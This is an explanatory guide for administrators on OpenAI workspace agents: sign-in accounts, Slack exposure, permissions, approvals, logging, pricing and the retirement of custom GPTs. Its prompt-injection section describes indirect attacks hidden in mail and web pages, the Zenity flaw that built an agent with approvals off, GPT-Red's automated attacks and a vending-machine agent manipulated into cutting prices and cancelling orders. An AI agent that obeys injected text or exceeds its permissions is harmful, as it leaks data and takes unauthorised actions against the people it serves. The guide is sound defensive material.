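With an end-user account, each person who runs the agent signs in to the app as themselves. If two salespeople ask the same agent for recent mail about a customer, it searches each person's own mailbox. The outside service applies its usual permissions, so nobody can get a file through the agent that they couldn't open directly.

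With an agent-owned account, the agent uses one login for everybody, and nobody has to sign in during a run. The outside service receives every request from the same account and can't identify which user made it, so a trainee who runs the agent can reach the same documents as the head of the department. If the login is the builder's own, the agent also sends email and edits files in the builder's name.

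For agent-owned accounts, OpenAI recommends a service account where possible. This is an account in the outside service that exists for a job instead of a person, such as a Google account for the Weekly Metrics Reporter. An administrator can limit its access to one spreadsheet and one folder, and that access doesn't grow when the agent's builder gets a promotion. But a service account that can open the whole company Drive exposes more than most personal accounts would.

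In August 2026, OpenAI introduced Codex service accounts, which are non-human identities inside ChatGPT that run coding jobs. Despite the similar name, they are separate from the service accounts that agents use in other applications, so an agent that reads a SharePoint folder still needs an account in SharePoint.

End-user accounts suit mail, calendars and anything else that differs from person to person, while agent-owned accounts suit things the whole team already shares, such as a ticket queue or a price list. An agent that people use only in ChatGPT can use both types of account.

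### Why Slack raises the stakes

An agent in Slack can't combine personal and shared connections, because every app it uses there needs a shared login. If a team starts with an agent in ChatGPT that searches each person's own mail and later adds it to a Slack channel, the builder has to replace the personal connections with shared ones. Connecting the builder's own account takes a minute, while a service account may need a request to the IT department.

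In ChatGPT, an agent's owner controls who can open it. In Slack, anyone in the channel may be able to ask it questions, and everyone there can read the answers. Large companies that run several Slack workspaces under the Enterprise Grid plan need to take particular care because, according to OpenAI, their users can invoke any agent added to one of the Slack workspaces they belong to.

If builders use a personal account anyway, OpenAI asks them to limit what the connection can do and to keep the agent in a trusted channel with only company employees. They should therefore check the channel for guests and outside contractors first.

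To give an agent a handle in Slack, builders need permission to manage user groups. OpenAI requires the company to grant this permission to all its Slack users, not just builders. A company that reserves it for administrators has to decide whether an agent is worth the change.

### A mailbox in the wrong channel

Suppose an account manager at the booking company from the previous section builds an agent that answers questions about contract renewals by searching Gmail for the latest emails with a customer. In ChatGPT, colleagues connect their own mailboxes, and the agent works well. The team asks for it in a Slack channel with 40 members. The account manager switches Gmail to an agent-owned account, connects their own mailbox and adds the channel.

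A colleague asks, "What's the latest on Harbor Hotels?" The agent finds the customer's request for a discount and an email in which the account manager told HR that the salesperson responsible for Harbor Hotels was performing badly. It includes both in its answer, which 40 people can read. Nobody attacked the agent, and the colleague's question was reasonable, but Gmail would never have shown the colleague that email.

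Some of the available settings would have prevented this, while others have no effect on it:

| Setting | Would it have stopped the leak? |
|---|---|
| End-user account for Gmail | Yes. The agent would have searched the colleague's own mailbox, but only in ChatGPT, since Slack doesn't support this login. |
| Agent-owned account using a service account | Yes, if its mailbox held only renewal correspondence. |
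| No permission to publish agents with shared logins | Probably. The account manager would have needed someone else to publish the agent. |
| "Always ask" for write actions | No. Searching mail is a read action. |
| A constraint against searching for "performance" | No. The agent searched for "Harbor Hotels", and the message contained that name. |
| Compliance logs | No. They would help an administrator reconstruct the leak afterward. |

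The service account is the right fix if the agent has to stay in Slack. The company could create a renewals mailbox, have staff copy customer correspondence to it and connect only that mailbox. If this is too much work, the team can keep using the agent in ChatGPT with end-user accounts.

### What role permissions control

The permission to publish agents with shared logins needs the tightest control of all the role permissions for agents. OpenAI warns that anyone who can use such an agent may be able to see data or take actions as its creator. It recommends granting the permission only to people who understand this risk, keeping the audience small, avoiding sensitive apps and auditing the agents regularly. Administrators can also choose which roles may use the Slack bot for agents.

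Since August 13, 2026, OpenAI has combined a member's custom roles additively in Enterprise and Edu workspaces. For the permissions this covers, a member has a permission if any one of their roles allows it. If an analyst's finance role has a permission set to Off but a second role for a pilot project has it set to On, the analyst keeps it. A role left on Default can also allow it, because that role inherits the workspace-wide setting. Removing a permission can therefore be harder than granting it, because an administrator has to check every role the person holds.

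Administrators also decide which apps and actions are available in the workspace. If no agent needs to delete files from Google Drive, administrators can disable that action for everyone rather than relying on each builder's settings.

Role permissions don't limit what an agent does once a permitted person starts it. In the Harbor Hotels example, everyone in the channel was allowed to use the agent.

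### What approvals catch

The default setting for write actions is "Always ask". Depending on the app, a builder can instead choose "Never ask" or a Custom setting that applies different approval rules to different actions. For example, the Weekly Metrics Reporter could create its document without asking but wait for approval before emailing the link.

Approvals don't cover reading. An agent can search a mailbox, open a contract and quote from it in its answer without pausing for approval, so approval settings don't keep confidential material from people who can use the agent.

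Approvals also depend on how carefully the approver checks each request. An email with a wrong sales figure looks just like one with the right figure, so the approver has to open the source to tell them apart. Someone who gets 50 similar requests a day will probably stop checking the source.

On June 8, 2026, OpenAI gave administrators a similar but separate setting, App permissions, which determines when ChatGPT asks members before using their connected apps. The default, "Important actions", lets ChatGPT read freely but makes it ask before steps that could have a meaningful effect elsewhere, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo. The release note doesn't mention workspace agents, so this setting may not override a builder's "Never ask".

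### Limiting what an agent may ask of an app

Constraints limit how an agent can use an available action. OpenAI's examples include an email action that can send only to addresses at one domain and an agent that can read only one particular Google Doc. The builder describes the restriction in ordinary language, ChatGPT turns it into a rule, and the builder reviews the rule before saving it. Administrators can set the same kind of limits for the whole workspace.

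The review matters because a sentence can allow more than its author intended. For example, "Only email people at our company" may become a rule that permits every address at the company's domain, including mailing lists with outside members. Builders should test each constraint with a request it should block.

Constraints govern the request an agent sends to an app but don't filter the data that comes back. OpenAI gives the example of a rule that stops an agent from searching email for the word "confidential". A search for something else can still return a message that contains the word. A rule that names the one document an agent may read is therefore much stronger than one that lists forbidden search terms.

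Some newer controls do work on content. OpenAI announced them on October 16, 2026, for the Google Drive, Microsoft Teams and Outlook apps in some Enterprise workspaces. In Outlook, administrators can exclude messages by sensitivity label, a marking such as "Confidential" that a company attaches to its mail. This fills part of the gap if someone has labeled the messages correctly. The announcement doesn't address workspace agents specifically, so an administrator should test the exclusion with an agent before relying on it.

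### Finding out what happened and stopping an agent

The Compliance API gives Enterprise and Edu administrators each agent's full configuration, a record of every change to it and a trace of every run. Companies can export the logs to the systems they already use for security monitoring, audits or legal requests. In the Harbor Hotels case, an administrator could see when the account manager switched the Gmail login and which later runs used it.

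The logs arrive too late to prevent the actions they record. An agent can send an email in seconds, but OpenAI writes the logs in batches of about ten minutes and aims to include 99% of events within 30 minutes.

Business administrators can see agents' activity and usage in the admin console, but OpenAI offers the Compliance Platform only to Enterprise and Edu customers. If a Business workspace has agents that write to important systems, someone should regularly review the agents' recent runs.

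Changes to an agent's settings are as important to monitor as its runs. *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026), an announcement from Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, reports that a flaw in the agent builder let a malicious link create an agent with an employee's access and its approvals switched off. Zenity says OpenAI fixed the flaw in June, within four days of its report. Alerts for new agents and for approvals changed to "Never ask" would help an administrator notice a similar attack.

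If an agent misbehaves, administrators can unpublish or delete it in the admin console or through an API, according to OpenAI's security overview. Deletion is permanent, so unpublishing is the better first step while somebody investigates. The overview doesn't specify whether unpublishing also stops the agent's schedules and Slack channels, so administrators should check both and, in an emergency, also revoke the agent's logins to outside services.

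Suspending an agent doesn't recall emails it has sent or restore spreadsheets it has overwritten. For agents that write to other systems, OpenAI advises administrators to decide, before many people start using them, how they will review actions, reverse mistakes and respond to incidents.

### Prompt injection when nobody is watching

The controls so far deal mostly with colleagues and mistakes, but outsiders can also misuse an agent through prompt injection, which is text that tries to make an AI system follow someone else's instructions. Fortune (2025) describes attackers hiding such text in websites, documents or emails, sometimes where a human reader can't see it. An agent that follows it might forward its user's email to a stranger.

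OpenAI calls an attack direct when the user tries to override the system's rules, and indirect when the instructions arrive in material the system reads. Indirect attacks are the main concern for workspace agents, because their users are colleagues but much of what they read comes from elsewhere. The Product Feedback Router reads public forums, so its input can include text from anyone who can post there. The Lead Outreach Agent reads inquiries from strangers.

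Someone working with an agent in a chat may notice it opening an unrelated file and stop it, but nobody is watching a run scheduled for 3 a.m. If the agent is also allowed to act without approval, it can finish the harmful step before anyone looks at the run. The result may look normal, because an agent can do something else along the way and still write the expected summary. Memory could prolong the problem if the agent saves the planted text in its notes and reads it again in later runs.

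Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* (2025) reports that the security company Radware found a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that could have let attackers extract data from users' connected Gmail accounts, and that OpenAI patched it.

### What OpenAI does about it

OpenAI said in its April announcement that built-in safeguards help workspace agents keep following their instructions when they encounter misleading content, including prompt injection. It didn't describe the safeguards there, but it has since published more about how it trains its models to resist such attacks.

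OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an AI model the company built to attack its other models. In each training scenario, GPT-Red controls one thing, such as the body of an email, part of a file or the output of a tool. It earns a reward when its text makes the defending model do something it shouldn't. The defender earns a reward when it resists and still completes its original task, so it gains nothing by refusing to work. OpenAI trained GPT-Red and a group of defenders together, which forced GPT-Red to keep finding new attacks. OpenAI then used those attacks to train GPT-5.6.

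OpenAI added another layer of protection with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company monitors for signs of misaligned behavior in every outside use of Astra that involves tools. This monitoring may catch some agents that have followed injected instructions, although OpenAI doesn't present it mainly as a defense against injection.

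### What the tests measured

In OpenAI's older test for connected apps, testers put known attacks, in the form of hostile instructions, into the data an app returned and checked whether the model still followed its real instructions. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's August update on the model's safety, reports scores between 0.998 and 1.000 for all the listed models, where 1 is perfect. A month later, OpenAI dropped the test from Astra's system card because recent models had reached its ceiling.

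GPT-Red is a harder test because it looks for attacks that work on the specific model being tested. To compare it with people, OpenAI recreated a public competition in indirect prompt injection, using scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. GPT-Red and human testers each tried to attack GPT-5.1, a model from 2025. Later tests count how many individual attempts succeed. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports the indirect injection results for GPT-5.6, and *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports one for GPT-6 Sol, another model in the GPT-6 family.

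| Model | Type of attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Indirect, by human testers | Succeeded in 13% of scenarios |
| GPT-5.1 | Indirect, by GPT-Red | Succeeded in 84% of scenarios |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct, by GPT-Red | 0.05% of attempts succeeded |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect | 3.77% of attempts succeeded |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Indirect | 3.32% of attempts succeeded |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Indirect | 2.94% of attempts succeeded |
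| GPT-6 Astra | Indirect | 0.21% of attempts succeeded |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect | 2.87% of attempts succeeded |

The GPT-5.1 figures count scenarios in which at least one attack worked, so they aren't comparable with the later ones. From GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, the share of successful indirect attacks fell within a few months to about one eighteenth of its earlier level. This drop also shows how little the older test of known attacks could reveal, since a version of GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score on it.

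As TechRepublic points out, an administrator can't use these percentages to estimate the risk of a real breach. Most outsiders don't have anything as capable as GPT-Red. But OpenAI trained its models on GPT-Red's attacks and then tested them against GPT-Red in new settings, so someone with a different method might succeed more often than GPT-Red did.

Protection also depends on which model an agent uses. GPT-Red could break nearly every model it attacked, up to and including GPT-5.5. Astra's score doesn't apply to an agent that still runs on GPT-5.5, so builders should check the model setting before relying on that score.

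Repeated attempts increase the risk of a successful attack, particularly for an agent that starts whenever a message arrives. VentureBeat reported tests of an Anthropic model in which, without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. With safeguards, the figure for 200 attempts was still 57.1%.

If 200 attempts against Astra each had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would have roughly a one-in-three chance of succeeding at least once. By the same rough calculation, an attacker would almost always succeed against the Anthropic model. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that resists an attack once will often resist it again. But an attacker can also learn from failures, so even a very low success rate per attempt doesn't justify giving an agent unlimited access.

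In a test by OpenAI, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red practiced on a simulation, then used what it had learned against the real agent. The agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a new item worth more than $100 to sell for 50 cents, and canceled another customer's order. It had permission to do all of this without anyone's approval.

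### How much to let an agent do alone

In December 2025, Fortune reported that OpenAI thought some attacks on AI browsers, including its own Atlas, would probably persist. The newer models are much harder to fool, but some attacks still succeeded in every test above. An unattended agent therefore needs limits that still hold if the model follows the wrong instructions.

The Weekly Metrics Reporter can reasonably run without approvals. It reads one spreadsheet that only employees edit. If its service account can open only that spreadsheet and the report folder, and a constraint limits its email to the metrics team, the worst likely outcome is a wrong or strange report that colleagues can question. Requiring approval every Friday would add little protection and would leave the report unsent whenever the analyst is away.

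The Lead Outreach Agent, by contrast, reads messages from strangers, has access to sales records and writes to people outside the company. A constraint on recipients doesn't help much, because every new lead has a different address, so requiring approval before sending is worth the delay. The agent can still do the research and prepare drafts overnight for a salesperson to check in the morning. Creating a draft may count as a write action, so the builder would use the Custom setting to allow drafts without approval but require it for sending.

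Many agents fall between these two. If a feedback agent files 30 tickets a week, approving them one by one might take half an hour, while deleting a bad ticket takes seconds. The team could let the agent create tickets freely and require approval before it closes or deletes any. If the agent could also email customers, a person should approve each email before it goes out.

### Checklist for an administrator

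1. Give permission to publish agents with shared logins to a few trained builders, and check every role they hold.
2. Disable app actions that no agent in the workspace needs.
3. Create a service account for each app that a Slack agent uses, then sign in to it and see what it can open.
4. Look through the members of a Slack channel, including guests, before connecting an agent to it.
5. Keep "Always ask" for steps that reach people outside the company or are hard to undo.
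6. Test each constraint with a request it should block.
7. Check which model every unattended agent uses.
8. On Enterprise and Edu plans, set alerts for changes to agents' logins and approvals. On Business, review agents in the admin console on a fixed day.
9. Name the people who can suspend an agent and revoke its logins, and have them practice on a test agent.

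## What a run costs and whether the agents save work

OpenAI charges for workspace agents by the number of tokens each run uses. Tokens are small pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes. By a rough conversion, a typical run costs between 20 cents and a dollar, so the time people spend checking the result often matters more than the price.

### From a free preview to credits

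OpenAI originally planned to start charging on May 6, 2026. On May 21, it announced in the *ChatGPT Business* release notes that it had extended the free period to July 6. Enterprise and Edu customers got the same extension.

On July 6, OpenAI began charging Enterprise workspaces for agent runs in credits, the unit it uses to bill organizations for metered features. In an earlier version of its *ChatGPT Rate Card (Business, Enterprise/Edu)*, OpenAI promised a free preview until June 2026 for runs started outside ChatGPT, such as in Slack. The current version lists no separate terms for these runs, so a question should cost the same in Slack as in ChatGPT.

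Custom GPTs never had a price of their own. OpenAI's rate card doesn't list them separately, so a message to one should cost the same as any other chat message. On credit-based plans, messages to Instant, ChatGPT's fast model, use no credits, so the seat price covers GPTs that use it. Many people thought the seat price covered all custom GPTs, but OpenAI charges about 10 credits for a message to a reasoning model such as GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 50 for a Pro model.

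A team that replaces an Instant-based GPT with an agent therefore takes on a new cost. Replacing a GPT that needs a reasoning model may instead save credits, since a short agent run can cost fewer than 10.

### What each plan pays

Business customers pay for seats first. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* FAQ, a Standard seat costs $25 a month, or $20 with annual billing. A Premium seat costs $125, or $100 with annual billing, and includes five times as much usage.

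Agent runs draw on the usage included with each seat, which is shared with Codex, the Office add-ins and ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's general agent for longer tasks. Once members use up their allowance, they can continue only if the workspace has bought credits, which are valid for 12 months in most countries. OpenAI gives no fixed conversion between included usage and credits, so a Business team can't calculate in advance how many runs its seats will cover.

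The calculation gets harder in December 2026, when OpenAI starts combining this allowance with the one for ordinary chat. According to OpenAI's *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits*, the company will measure both in tokens and won't count Instant messages. Someone who spends the morning asking a reasoning model questions may have less left for agent runs in the afternoon. OpenAI expects most people won't have to wait for a reset more often than before, but Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users*, reported that the company hadn't disclosed the size of the new limits.

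Enterprise customers have one of two kinds of contract. Under the first, the organization buys a pool of credits that all its members share, as OpenAI's *Flexible pricing for the Enterprise, Edu, and Business plans* describes. Under the second, OpenAI bills for tokens in dollars.

Edu workspaces also buy a shared pool of credits, but it's unclear what they pay for agents. OpenAI's July notice listed Enterprise and Edu for the Excel add-in but only Enterprise for agents. OpenAI's published agent rates apply to Business and Enterprise. A university should ask its account team for the rate before it puts an agent in a busy channel.

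### How OpenAI calculates the price of a run

OpenAI counts three kinds of tokens, multiplies each by its own rate and adds the results:

> Credits per run = (input tokens × input rate + cached input tokens × cached rate + output tokens × output rate) ÷ 1,000,000

Input is what the model reads, such as instructions, files and the data an app returns. An agent usually rereads much of this at every step. Cached input is the part the system processed recently and can reuse at a lower price. Output is what the model writes, including any code.

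In late November 2026, OpenAI listed one model for workspace agents, GPT-5.6. Its rates per million tokens were 100 credits for input, 10 for cached input and 500 for output.

OpenAI gives the example of a run with 20,000 input tokens, 80,000 cached input tokens and 5,000 output tokens. This run cost 7.25 credits at the rates for the older GPT-5.5 and costs 5.3 at the GPT-5.6 rates (2 for input, 0.8 for cached input and 2.5 for output). OpenAI estimates that a typical run uses between 5 and 25 credits.

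These rates may be temporary, because they match the promotional price of GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI had promised to keep until at least November 21. ChatGPT Work also offers a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, which would do the example task for 2.45 credits if it used the same number of tokens.

Customers with dollar contracts pay OpenAI $4 per million input tokens, $0.40 per million cached and $20 per million output. Comparing these rates with the credit rates gives 4 cents per credit. That price is inferred, not published, and OpenAI's *Manage usage limits and overages in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* warns administrators against assuming a general conversion, so the dollar amounts below are only a rough guide.

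Customers on dollar contracts also pay fees for some features. Web search costs $10 per 1,000 searches, plus the cost of the tokens in the search results. Making 20 searches in a run would add at least 20 cents, nearly doubling the price of OpenAI's example.

### A weekly report and a busy Slack channel

The Weekly Metrics Reporter runs once a week but takes many steps, from opening the spreadsheet to emailing the link. A Slack agent that answers questions about company policy does less work each time but runs far more often. The table is based on 100 questions a day and 22 working days a month. The token counts for the Weekly Metrics Reporter are assumed, and those for the Slack agent come from OpenAI's example.

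| | Weekly report | Slack agent |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens per run | 60,000 (6 credits) | 20,000 (2 credits) |
| Cached input tokens per run | 300,000 (3 credits) | 80,000 (0.8 credits) |
| Output tokens per run | 12,000 (6 credits) | 5,000 (2.5 credits) |
| Total per run | 15 credits | 5.3 credits |
| Average runs per month | 4.3 | 2,200 |
| Total per month | 65 credits, about $2.60 | 11,660 credits, about $466 |

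Few companies would need to think about the cost of the report. The Slack agent costs about 180 times as much per month, although each run is cheaper. Changing one assumption at a time shows what drives its bill:

| Change to the Slack agent | Credits per month | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as much cached input | 13,420 | 15% |
| Twice as much new input | 16,060 | 38% |
| Twice as much output | 17,160 | 47% |
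| No caching, so all input costs the full rate | 27,500 | 136% |
| A reply to every message, with 400 messages a day | 46,640 | 300% |
| 25 credits per run, the top of OpenAI's typical range | 55,000 | 372% |

The cost depends most on how much work each run involves, closely followed by the number of runs. A rate card doesn't show how much work a run will involve, so a team should try 20 or 30 real questions and check how many credits they use. If runs are expensive, the builder can remove files the agent doesn't need or lower its reasoning effort. Higher effort doesn't change the price per token, but the model may use more tokens.

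The number of runs is easier to control. In this example, the agent would avoid 300 unnecessary runs a day if it were set to reply only when someone mentions it.

### How limits cap the bill

Most of the limits that could stop an expensive agent are off by default. OpenAI's *Managing credits and spend controls in ChatGPT Business* describes the main ones for Business workspaces.

| Limit | Plan | Default | What it does |
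|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly credit limit by seat type or person | Business | None | Caps what each member can use beyond the included allowance |
| Monthly recharge limit | Business | None | Caps automatic purchases of credits, if the owner has turned them on |
| Monthly usage limit per person | Enterprise and Edu | None | Blocks further metered use by that person |
| Overage limit | Enterprise and Edu with credits | No limit | Caps use after the shared pool runs out |
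| Monthly budget | Enterprise with dollar billing | None | Pauses metered features when spending reaches the cap |

Suppose an Enterprise workspace has 12,000 credits left for the month and only the Slack agent is using them. If the agent answers 100 questions a day, it uses 530 credits a day and the pool lasts all month. If someone sets it to reply to all 400 daily messages, it uses 2,120 credits a day and empties the pool on the sixth working day.

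The overage limit determines what happens next. At the default of "No limit", the agent keeps running, and OpenAI may bill the company for another 34,640 credits, or about $1,390, by the end of the month. With a limit of 0, OpenAI blocks new requests that use credits, although runs already in progress can finish and go slightly over. The block also affects colleagues who need credits for other work, such as Codex tasks. Since a usage alert alone won't stop the agent, an administrator can combine an early alert with a modest overage limit, which leaves time to fix the agent before OpenAI blocks requests.

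Personal limits may not restrict an agent's usage in Slack, because OpenAI's guide to these limits doesn't specify whose limit a Slack run counts against. The setting name "No limit" can also mislead. It means there is no cap when applied to overage, but a group of users with this setting inherits the workspace's default limit.

### What Rippling and OpenAI report

The best-known figure for time saved comes from the software company Rippling, where a sales consultant built an agent without engineers. The agent researches accounts, summarizes recorded sales calls and posts a brief on each deal in Slack. In OpenAI's launch announcement, Ankur Bhatt of Rippling said work that used to take sales representatives 5 to 6 hours a week now "runs automatically in the background on every deal".

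If that means 5 to 6 hours for each representative, it's a large saving. But Bhatt didn't say how Rippling measured the hours, how many people used the agent or how long they spent reading and correcting its briefs. A representative with ten deals a week who spent half an hour checking each brief would lose most or all of the saving. The announcement was also unlikely to include a customer whose agent had been disappointing.

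OpenAI's other example is the agent its accountants use for the month-end close. OpenAI reports that it "completes the work in minutes".

Those minutes are the agent's running time. OpenAI doesn't report how long the accountants took before, how long they now spend on review or how many errors they find. The agent does produce workpapers with its inputs and control totals, which let a reviewer confirm that no entries are missing without redoing the work. This should shorten the review, and it makes OpenAI's account more persuasive.

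Neither account is a controlled comparison of similar work done with and without the agent over the same period. OpenAI's product page, *Scale your team with workspace agents*, says agents free employees for "higher-value work" but gives no measurements. OpenAI's analytics report the number of runs and users for each agent, which can show that an agent is popular but not that it saves time.

A company can run its own small comparison. A sales team could assign its next 40 deals at random, half to the agent and half to people working as before. Everybody would record the minutes they spend on each brief, including checking and corrections, and a manager who doesn't know which briefs came from the agent would grade them. This would take a few weeks, and the company would learn more about its own sales work than it could from either of OpenAI's examples.

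### When an agent pays for itself

An agent has to save enough of people's time to cover its setup, its credits, and the work of checking and repairing its results:

> Weekly saving = (minutes without the agent − minutes checking, repairing and maintaining) × cost of a minute − price of the run
>
> Weeks to break even = cost of setup ÷ weekly saving

Suppose an analyst costs the booking company $60 an hour, or $1 a minute, and takes 90 minutes to write the weekly report by hand. With the agent, the analyst spends 15 minutes checking each report. One report in ten is so wrong that the analyst has to rewrite it, which adds an average of 9 minutes a week. Maintaining the agent takes another 6 minutes. The total is 30 minutes a week, so the agent saves 60 minutes, worth $60. Each run costs about 60 cents, which leaves a net saving of about $59.40 a week. If setup and testing took 12 hours, or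 $720, the company recovers that cost in the 13th week.

| Situation | Staff time with the agent | Weekly saving | Breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 30 minutes | $59.40 | Week 13 |
| Credits cost twice as much | 30 minutes | $58.80 | Week 13 |
| Checking takes 60 minutes | 75 minutes | $14.40 | Week 50 |
| Checking takes 75 minutes | 90 minutes | −$0.60 | Never |

Doubling the price of credits barely changes the break-even point, while an extra 45 minutes of checking delays it by most of a year. It is therefore better to spend time making the report easier to check than reducing the tokens it uses. For example, the agent could list the spreadsheet row behind each figure so the analyst doesn't have to search for it.

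For the Slack agent, the main risk is wrong answers. Each answer costs about 21 cents, which is worth paying if it saves somebody 13 seconds. Suppose a colleague would need 4 minutes to answer a question, and the person asking spends 1 minute checking the agent's source. If one answer in ten is wrong and takes 20 minutes to fix, errors add an average of 2 minutes per question. The agent then saves 1 minute per question, or about $1,730 a month after the cost of credits. At an error rate of about 14%, the time saved would only cover the cost of the credits.

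Replying to every message would also use up most of that saving. The 6,600 extra runs would cost about $1,400 a month, not counting the time people spend reading the answers.

A team that already has a GPT should compare the agent with the GPT, not with doing everything by hand. Suppose a GPT has cut the weekly report from 90 minutes to 50, including the time the analyst spends pasting in figures and emailing the result. Replacing it with the agent saves another 20 minutes a week, and the company doesn't recover the setup cost until week 38. The analyst may have to rebuild part of the agent before then if the report changes substantially.

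## How plugins became the official replacement for custom GPTs

In April 2026, OpenAI told GPT owners that they would soon be able to convert their GPTs into workspace agents. Over the next few months, it brought plugins into ordinary ChatGPT and began releasing other products that do the work it had introduced agents for. In September, it announced that it would retire custom GPTs and help owners move them to plugins rather than workspace agents.

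### From a Codex feature to the Plugin Directory

When workspace agents became generally available on May 22, plugins were still a feature of Codex, where they let people reuse a setup across projects. OpenAI then began adding plugins for office work. On June 2, it released plugins for six fields, including sales, product design and investment banking, and 66 others that each connect a single app. Three days later, it let members of eligible Enterprise workspaces share plugins they had built.

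OpenAI moved plugins into ChatGPT on July 9. It replaced the App Directory, where people had looked for connections to outside services, with a Plugin Directory. On the same day it made skills generally available to Enterprise and Edu customers and launched ChatGPT Work. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job* explains that ChatGPT selects relevant plugins automatically, or users can type @ and an app's name. Users already knew the second method from GPTs.

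OpenAI gave no sign in July that custom GPTs would end. On July 31 it announced that it was retiring its own DALL·E GPT, but said this didn't affect image-generating GPTs built by users.

By August 18, however, people on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans could no longer create or publish GPTs, according to an OpenAI help article quoted as it stood that day in a post on OpenAI's forum, *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026). They could still use their existing GPTs, and edit them if their subscription allowed it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) contain no announcement of the change between late June and the end of October, so it is unclear when it took effect.

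Individuals lost the ability to create GPTs at least two months before Enterprise workspaces did. In April, VentureBeat's sources at OpenAI had expected organizations to give up their GPTs first and individuals to keep theirs for the foreseeable future.

### The retirement timetable

OpenAI announced the retirement on September 11, 2026. It applies to all ChatGPT plans, but OpenAI published detailed dates only for what it calls "affected" Enterprise workspaces. Edu workspaces and personal accounts have to follow the notices they receive. Several of the dates have moved:

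| Date | What happens | Date given at another time |
|---|---|---|
| By August 18, 2026 | Personal accounts can't create GPTs | None found |
| September 11, 2026 | OpenAI announces the retirement | None |
| September 22, 2026 | Migration to plugins starts in affected Enterprise workspaces | September 17 |
| October 26, 2026 | Affected Enterprise workspaces can't create GPTs | September 25 |
| December 11, 2026 | Standard retirement | None |
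| February 28, 2027 | Retirement for FedRAMP workspaces and approved deferrals | February 11 |

The earlier September dates come from the software company Pickaxe, which copied OpenAI's schedule onto its blog. OpenAI's release note is dated September 11 but gives the later dates, so OpenAI probably edited it after publication. The change gave Enterprise customers another month to create GPTs, but those GPTs wouldn't last any longer, since one created on October 26 would still retire 46 days later.

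The last row covers FedRAMP workspaces and Enterprise customers whose request for a delay OpenAI has approved. FedRAMP is the US government's security approval program for cloud services, and workspaces under it can still create GPTs. In early November, OpenAI gave February 11 as the date for both groups, but *Retiro de GPT personalizados* (Blanco, 2026), a December 2 article based on OpenAI's retirement FAQ, gives February 28. An administrator with a deferral should confirm the date with OpenAI and plan for February 11 until then. Blanco also notes that a deferral doesn't by itself restore permission to create GPTs.

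Blanco reads the December 11 date as applying to every plan. OpenAI was more cautious in early November and told people to follow the notice for their own account. For anyone who hasn't received a later date in writing, it is safest to assume the deadline is December 11.

The date depends on where somebody created the GPT, not on who uses it. According to OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ*, a public GPT from an affected Enterprise workspace follows the Enterprise schedule even when someone opens it from a free account.

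December 11 is also the day OpenAI shuts down several older models in its API, including GPT-5 and o3. Blanco warns against confusing the two events. If a company's own software calls one of those models by name, moving its GPTs to plugins won't keep that software working.

### What a plugin contains

A plugin's instructions sit in one or more skills, which can come with reference files. Other parts are optional:

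- apps, such as Google Drive
- settings for custom MCP connections
- app templates, which guide an administrator through connecting a service that needs settings specific to the company, such as a Snowflake database
- starter prompts, which do the same job as a GPT's conversation starters
- since September 29, interactive panels and forms, or viewers for particular types of file

Suppose the booking company from the earlier sections has a GPT that answers support staff's questions about refunds. Its instructions are to quote the relevant clause, calculate the amount and refer exceptions to a manager. Its two files are the refund policy and the price list. As a plugin, this would be one skill with two reference files. If the company later wants ChatGPT to look up the customer's booking, the company can include a connection in the same plugin.

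OpenAI directs people who want to build a new reusable workflow to a tool called Plugin Creator. In some regions, Codex users on a Mac can also perform a task once while a feature called Record & Replay records it, and Codex turns the recording into a skill. This suits procedures that are easier to show than to describe, such as filling in a form in an old program.

A GPT is a separate version of ChatGPT that a user opens, while a plugin adds to the conversation or task they already have open. The same plugin can work in Chat, Work and Codex, and, since September 23, in voice conversations. A support employee could therefore ask about a refund while drafting an email to the customer, and ChatGPT could use the refund plugin and the email app together.

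Access also works differently. Installing a plugin doesn't give a member access to the data behind it. The member also needs permission to use the plugin and each app it requires, and usually their own account with the outside service. Since October 8, administrators of Enterprise and Edu workspaces with role-based permissions have been able to make a plugin available, install it automatically or disable it for each role. The booking company could install the refund plugin for all support staff and leave it disabled for everyone else.

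Larger organizations can keep their plugins in a repository on GitHub, a service for storing and tracking code, and import them into ChatGPT as a private marketplace. ChatGPT checks the repository for changes every day. If someone corrects the refund policy there, colleagues get the correction without reinstalling the plugin, and GitHub keeps a record of who changed what.

### Why a simple GPT should become a plugin

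The refund GPT runs only when asked a question, and answers from two files. It doesn't need a schedule, a Slack channel or a memory of earlier runs, so most of what a workspace agent adds would go unused. The company would still have to enable agents, decide who may publish them and test the result. In an Enterprise workspace, it would also pay for each question as a metered run. A plugin used in Chat should fall under ordinary chat pricing, as the GPT did.

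A tutor with a Plus subscription can't use workspace agents, because OpenAI doesn't offer them on personal plans. Plugins are available on those plans, although the selection varies by plan and region.

A plugin can behave differently from the GPT it replaces, even with the same instructions. It works inside an ordinary conversation, where the user's saved memory and custom instructions may apply. GPTs don't use either. If an employee has told ChatGPT to keep every answer to one sentence, ChatGPT may leave out the clause that the refund skill requires. The company should test the plugin from a few employees' accounts as well as the builder's.

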